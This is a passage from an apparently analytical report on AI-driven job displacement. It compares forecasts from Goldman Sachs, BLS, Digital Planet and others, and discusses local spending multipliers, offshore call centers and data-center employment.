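Their paper begins with second-order effects, such as those on suppliers, logistics and local services when AI takes over quality control in car plants. The index measures none of these effects, and they leave the simulations that might do so to later work. They also repeat the claim that each high-tech job is associated with about five jobs in local services, a number far too large for household spending to explain.

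The two indexes rank different places as most at risk. Digital Planet expects the highest loss rates in technology and government centers such as San Jose, Washington and Durham, North Carolina. In the Iceberg Index, Delaware, South Dakota and Utah score higher than California because the index gives weight to administrative and financial work, which exists everywhere. Its state scores are also close together, so a small change in method could change a state's rank a lot. Tennessee is at 11.6 percent and Virginia at 12.48, while Ohio is at 11.8 percent in one passage and 11.34 in another.

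Chopra and colleagues checked their approach against actual use of Claude, and 69 percent of states fell into the same one of three groups on both measures. The check covered only technology occupations, which account for 2.2 percent of wages, so it provides little evidence about the administrative work that puts South Dakota ahead of California.

### Goldman Sachs

In August 2025, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. By mid-2026 they had raised their estimate to about 9 percent, or 15 million people over ten years.

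Goldman Sachs starts from a forecast that full adoption of AI will raise productivity by 15 percent. In the past, each 1 percent productivity gain from technology raised the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over the next two years, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact*. That ratio would give an increase of only 7.5 percentage points, less than Goldman's estimate, so the ratio Goldman used must be closer to 0.6. Past job destruction may include some losses at suppliers and shops, so a forecaster who applied a multiplier to Goldman's estimate of 15 million lost jobs could count those losses twice.

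Goldman does not expect the country to end up with 15 million fewer jobs. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads its global economics team, said on a Goldman Sachs podcast that US employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million. A 5 percent rise in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade, which would match the number of displaced workers. This calculation doesn't show that the rise will happen or that the new jobs will be in the same cities as the lost ones.

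Briggs has also addressed lost spending, though without calculating it. Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025) reports that when the estimate was still 6 to 7 percent, he said the displacement was probably too small to reduce total demand significantly. Even if that is right for the country, demand could fall significantly in a city where many offices cut staff in the same year. Daron Acemoglu, on the same podcast as Briggs, expected a net loss of less than 2 to 4 percent of jobs within five years.

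In October 2026, Briggs added that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent. He also found that automation eliminates more jobs when the economy is weak (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage-point rise in the national unemployment rate. If AI follows this pattern, many direct losses will come during a recession, when laid-off workers take longest to find new jobs and their households cut spending the most. Some of those losses could also result from the demand feedback described in the previous section.

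Goldman forecasts 2.4 percent economic growth and no recession in 2027, with one more year of few layoffs and little hiring before AI has a larger effect, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Weak hiring can hurt local businesses even when no one is laid off. For example, a graduate who would have moved to Boston for a first office job doesn't rent an apartment or buy lunch there.

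Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimates that AI had already caused a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. AI added about 9,000 jobs a month in occupations where it helps workers, which implies a loss of about 25,000 a month where it replaces them. The economist Elsie Peng notes that these figures don't fully capture hiring for data-center construction or the jobs that come from higher productivity and incomes, so the true net loss was probably smaller. The figures would also miss a waiter who lost a job because office workers ate out less, since the analysis sorts occupations by what AI can do in them.

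### Official projections and Oxford Economics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects 752,100 fewer office and administrative support jobs over the decade to 2035, partly because of AI. It expects professional, scientific and technical services to need 926,700 more workers, partly to meet demand for AI, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). Despite a year of rapid AI progress, the projected loss in office support hardly changed from the 761,900 jobs in BLS's previous projections, for 2024 to 2034.

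These BLS projections are net changes from all causes. They come from a model of the whole economy that includes an input-output table, so they account for changes in suppliers' orders. The model assumes that the economy will be near full employment at the end of the decade. Like the trucking model, it therefore can't produce a lasting rise in unemployment, however many office jobs disappear.

BLS published a ranking of occupations by AI exposure alongside the new projections. TechInformed reports that the ranking combines five outside sources and puts 206 occupations in the highest group, including web developers and customer service representatives. It compares occupations' exposure but doesn't predict which jobs will end. BLS calls any employment effects of AI highly uncertain in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

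While Digital Planet expects the largest losses in big cities, Oxford Economics expects those cities to gain the most, in *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026), because they have skilled workers and strong professional services, which industrial and rural areas often lack. Both forecasts could be right. If a law firm does the same work with fewer people, its city has higher output per worker but fewer legal jobs. Whether total employment in the city rises depends on who receives the savings and where they spend them.

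| Estimate | What it measures | Losses at suppliers and shops | Lower prices and new jobs | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Planet, 9.3 million jobs | Direct losses by area | Left out | New jobs left out; prices only through past averages | Left out |
| Chopra and colleagues, 11.7% of wages | Exposure | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Goldman Sachs, 9% of workers | People displaced over ten years | Not separated from direct losses | Expected, but not subtracted | Left out |
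| Goldman Sachs, 16,000 jobs a month | Net loss in affected occupations | Mostly missed | Partly included | Left out |
| Oxford Economics | Which regions benefit from AI | Not stated | Productivity gains | Not stated |
| BLS, 752,100 office support jobs | Net change from all causes | Included nationally | Included nationally | No moves between regions |

None of the six estimates gives a separate number for jobs lost at suppliers or local businesses. Digital Planet's estimate is the easiest to add those losses to because it comes closest to including only direct losses.

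### Office jobs in large cities

AI mainly affects office work, which is concentrated in large cities with many kinds of employers, whereas coal and factory closures hit places that depended on one industry. In Digital Planet's index, the information industry loses 18 percent of its jobs, and finance and professional services each lose about 16 percent, compared with 4 percent in manufacturing and 3.5 percent in mining.

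The direct losses could still be large relative to the local economy. Digital Planet expects the District of Columbia to lose 11.3 percent of its jobs. That figure is a projection, but it is larger than the recorded direct loss in the average Appalachian county with mine closures, where coal provided only 4.7 percent of jobs before the bust and a little over half of those disappeared.

High pay is one reason to expect each lost job to lead to more additional job losses. The jobs in Digital Planet's count pay roughly a fifth more than the average US job, so each one supports more local spending. The pay gap is much smaller than in coal, where Nason and colleagues found miners earned about twice as much as other local workers. Well-paid office workers also tend to have savings, and Briggs argues that they have more options when they lose a job, so their spending may fall by less than their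 pay.

The right multiplier also depends on the size of the area. As in the Austin example, a forecast for a whole metropolitan area should use a larger multiplier than one for the city center alone, even if the most visible job losses are at downtown lunch counters.

A big city normally has many other employers that laid-off workers can turn to. This helps most when only one company closes. For example, an accountant at a failed retailer can move to a hospital. It helps less if the retailer, the hospital and the accounting firm all adopt the same software. The studies of Chinese imports found a similar problem in towns where several local industries faced the same competition.

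Supplier losses should be smaller than after a closure, unless a city's offices lose their business to automated competitors elsewhere.

Some cities will also receive part of the money that employers save. San Francisco is among the places with the most income at risk in Digital Planet's index, but it is home to leading AI companies, their staff and many of their investors. A similar loss of office jobs would probably hurt shops more in a city without AI companies. This is a reason not to apply the same multiplier to every metropolitan area in the index.

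### What the early data show

Employment has begun to fall in some exposed occupations. The number of US customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. The number of secretaries outside medical, legal and executive offices fell by 1.8 percent. Young workers seem to have fared worse than others. Payroll data that Chopra and colleagues cite show a 13 percent relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

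Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports on 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total US employment grew by 0.8 percent. If they had grown at the same rate as total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. Not all of that gap is due to AI, since companies also move customer service abroad and office support was already shrinking before chatbots were introduced.

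Employers have publicly blamed AI for only about 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). By comparison, US employers laid off 1.6 million people for all reasons in September 2026 alone. The 208,000 figure leaves out jobs that employers stopped filling, and it may include layoffs that would have happened without AI.

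How much spending falls after a layoff depends on how long people are out of work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found people take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that workers aged 35 and older have suffered most. Five weeks' pay is about a tenth of a year's salary, which many office workers could cover from savings. Local shops would lose business for longer if the new job paid less than the old one.

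All these figures cover workers or occupations nationwide, so they can't show whether restaurants in San Jose or Washington have lost customers. Huang's study compared commuting zones, but its data end before generative AI spread. A newer comparison of cities would have to separate the effect of AI from other local changes, such as federal hiring in Washington and the technology industry's booms and busts.

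### A range for 100,000 lost jobs

Suppose AI eliminates 100,000 office jobs in several cities, a loss about as large as the gap in the 18 occupations. The next table applies five multipliers from the research on cities and coal mines to that loss.

| Additional jobs per direct job | Additional jobs lost | Total jobs lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 35,000 | 135,000 | The count covers only construction, retail and services, and stops after about a year |
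| 0.5 | 50,000 | 150,000 | The jobs are like the average US job, and wages and rents have had five years to adjust |
| 0.84 | 84,000 | 184,000 | The offices sell mainly outside their own cities, and their local suppliers lose business too |
| 1.0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | The offices close, there are few other employers nearby, and the count covers ten years |
| 1.6 | 160,000 | 260,000 | Each job supports as many others as Moretti's method attributes to a factory job in the 1980s and 1990s |

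The figures of 0.35 and 1.0 come from the coal busts of the 1980s and 2010s, 0.5 from Bartik and Sotherland, 0.84 from van Dijk and 1.6 from Moretti. None of these studies covered offices that kept their customers but replaced their staff. The coal multipliers include the effects of lower production, and the city multipliers average over growth and decline from many causes. The 1.0 figure is also doubtful for the reasons given earlier.

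For offices that keep their customers, the household example may be a better guide, because it includes only lost spending. Digital Planet's average pay is close to the pay in that example. With 100,000 direct losses, the additional losses would be:

- 50,000 jobs if the workers have no other income and stay out of work
- about 33,000 if benefits replace a third of the office workers' lost income
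- 12,500 if the workers soon find jobs that pay a quarter less, without taking them from anyone else

These figures aren't forecasts either. They leave out what owners and customers do with the savings, which could create jobs in the same cities or far away. They also don't account for displaced workers moving away.

The number of direct losses is more uncertain than the multiplier. The highest total in the table is less than twice the lowest, while the top of Digital Planet's range is seven times the bottom. A forecaster who can improve only one should usually work on the direct count.

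### Call centers that serve other countries

A call center in Manila that answers questions for American customers brings foreign income into the city, as a mine or factory does. Its workers spend their pay at local shops, and the center pays for office space, electricity and transport.

The effect of AI on Manila depends on who adopts it. If an American bank replaces a Manila call center with a chatbot, the center loses the whole contract. The effect on the city is the same as if the center had closed. Its suppliers lose business too, so an ordinary input-output multiplier is a reasonable starting point for estimating the indirect losses. If the call center adopts AI itself, it may keep the contract with fewer workers or win new clients with lower prices.

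Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a country that buys AI from foreign companies. Its residents can pay for that AI only with income from tradable industries. If trade is balanced, total spending in the country is

total spending = (1 − *a*) × tradable output ÷ (*t* + *s* × *b*)

where *a* is the share of revenue that tradable industries pay to foreign AI companies and *b* is the share that local services pay. Residents spend a share *t* of their budgets on tradable goods and a share *s* on local services that can use AI. The rest goes to services that only people provide.

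Suppose tradable output is $30 billion, *t* is 30 percent and *s* is 40 percent.

| Who pays 10 percent of revenue to foreign AI companies | Tradable output | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $30.0bn | $100.0bn |
| Local services | $30.0bn | $88.2bn |
| Tradable industries, with no extra sales | $30.0bn | $90.0bn |
| Tradable industries, with 20 percent more sales | $36.0bn | $108.0bn |

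A call center that uses AI to win foreign clients can earn more from them than it spends on the AI. A local accounting firm can't bring in foreign income this way because its customers are residents. Each payment it makes to a foreign AI company leaves less income in the country. In the second row, tradable output would have to grow by about 13 percent to bring total spending back to $100 billion.

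The result also depends on how much of the cost saving the AI company keeps. Levy Yeyati estimates from Brazil's economic accounts that further AI use in local services reduces the country's output net of imported AI if AI suppliers have more than about 15 percent of the bargaining power, even if the AI costs almost nothing to run. The threshold for tradable industries is about 66 percent. Residents may still be able to consume more if AI makes local services much cheaper.

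These results apply when wages can't fall any further, so that displaced workers stop working instead of accepting lower pay. Levy Yeyati also had no data on what AI suppliers charge or how many tasks they have taken over. The model is more useful for separating exporters from local services than for predicting what will happen in Brazil or the Philippines.

### From payroll to data centers

When an American office replaces workers with AI, more of the money stays in the country but usually goes to different places. Suppose an office pays 100 people a total of $10 million a year and replaces them with AI that costs $3 million. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that each $1 million spent on data processing and hosting supports 8.4 jobs, so the AI spending would support about 25 jobs at data centers and their suppliers, or fewer if much of it pays for imported chips. The other $7 million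 goes to the office's owners or customers, who may spend it anywhere.

Many of the jobs that AI spending has created so far are in construction. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) reports that employment in construction trades exposed to the data-center boom has risen by 216,000 since 2022. It also expects the United States to need about 500,000 more workers by 2030 to meet the growing demand for power. Goldman's figure for net job losses, 16,000 a month, adds up to about 190,000 a year. The construction figure can't simply be subtracted from that loss, because it covers several years and includes electricians and others who also work on ordinary buildings.

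Payroll savings have not paid for most of this construction. In March 2026, analysts expected the largest technology companies to invest $667 billion that year, 62 percent more than in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). If each of the 208,000 jobs that employers say they cut because of AI had paid $81,000 a year, employers would save about $17 billion annually. Investment would far exceed the payroll saved even if the true number of lost jobs were several times higher.

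Jobs constructing data centers depend on investors' expectations of future AI revenue. If the companies building them stop expanding, many of these jobs will end, while the offices that have already automated may not rehire. A long-term forecast should count construction workers separately from the smaller number of people who operate, repair and power the data centers.

The new jobs also require different skills. Evan Tylenda, a Goldman analyst, says that people displaced from knowledge work may not be well suited to the jobs in greatest demand, which include electrician, power-line worker, cleaner and home health aide. Even if data centers and power plants created a job for every displaced office worker, an accountant in Boston might have to retrain and move to take one, and the restaurants near the old office would still lose a customer.
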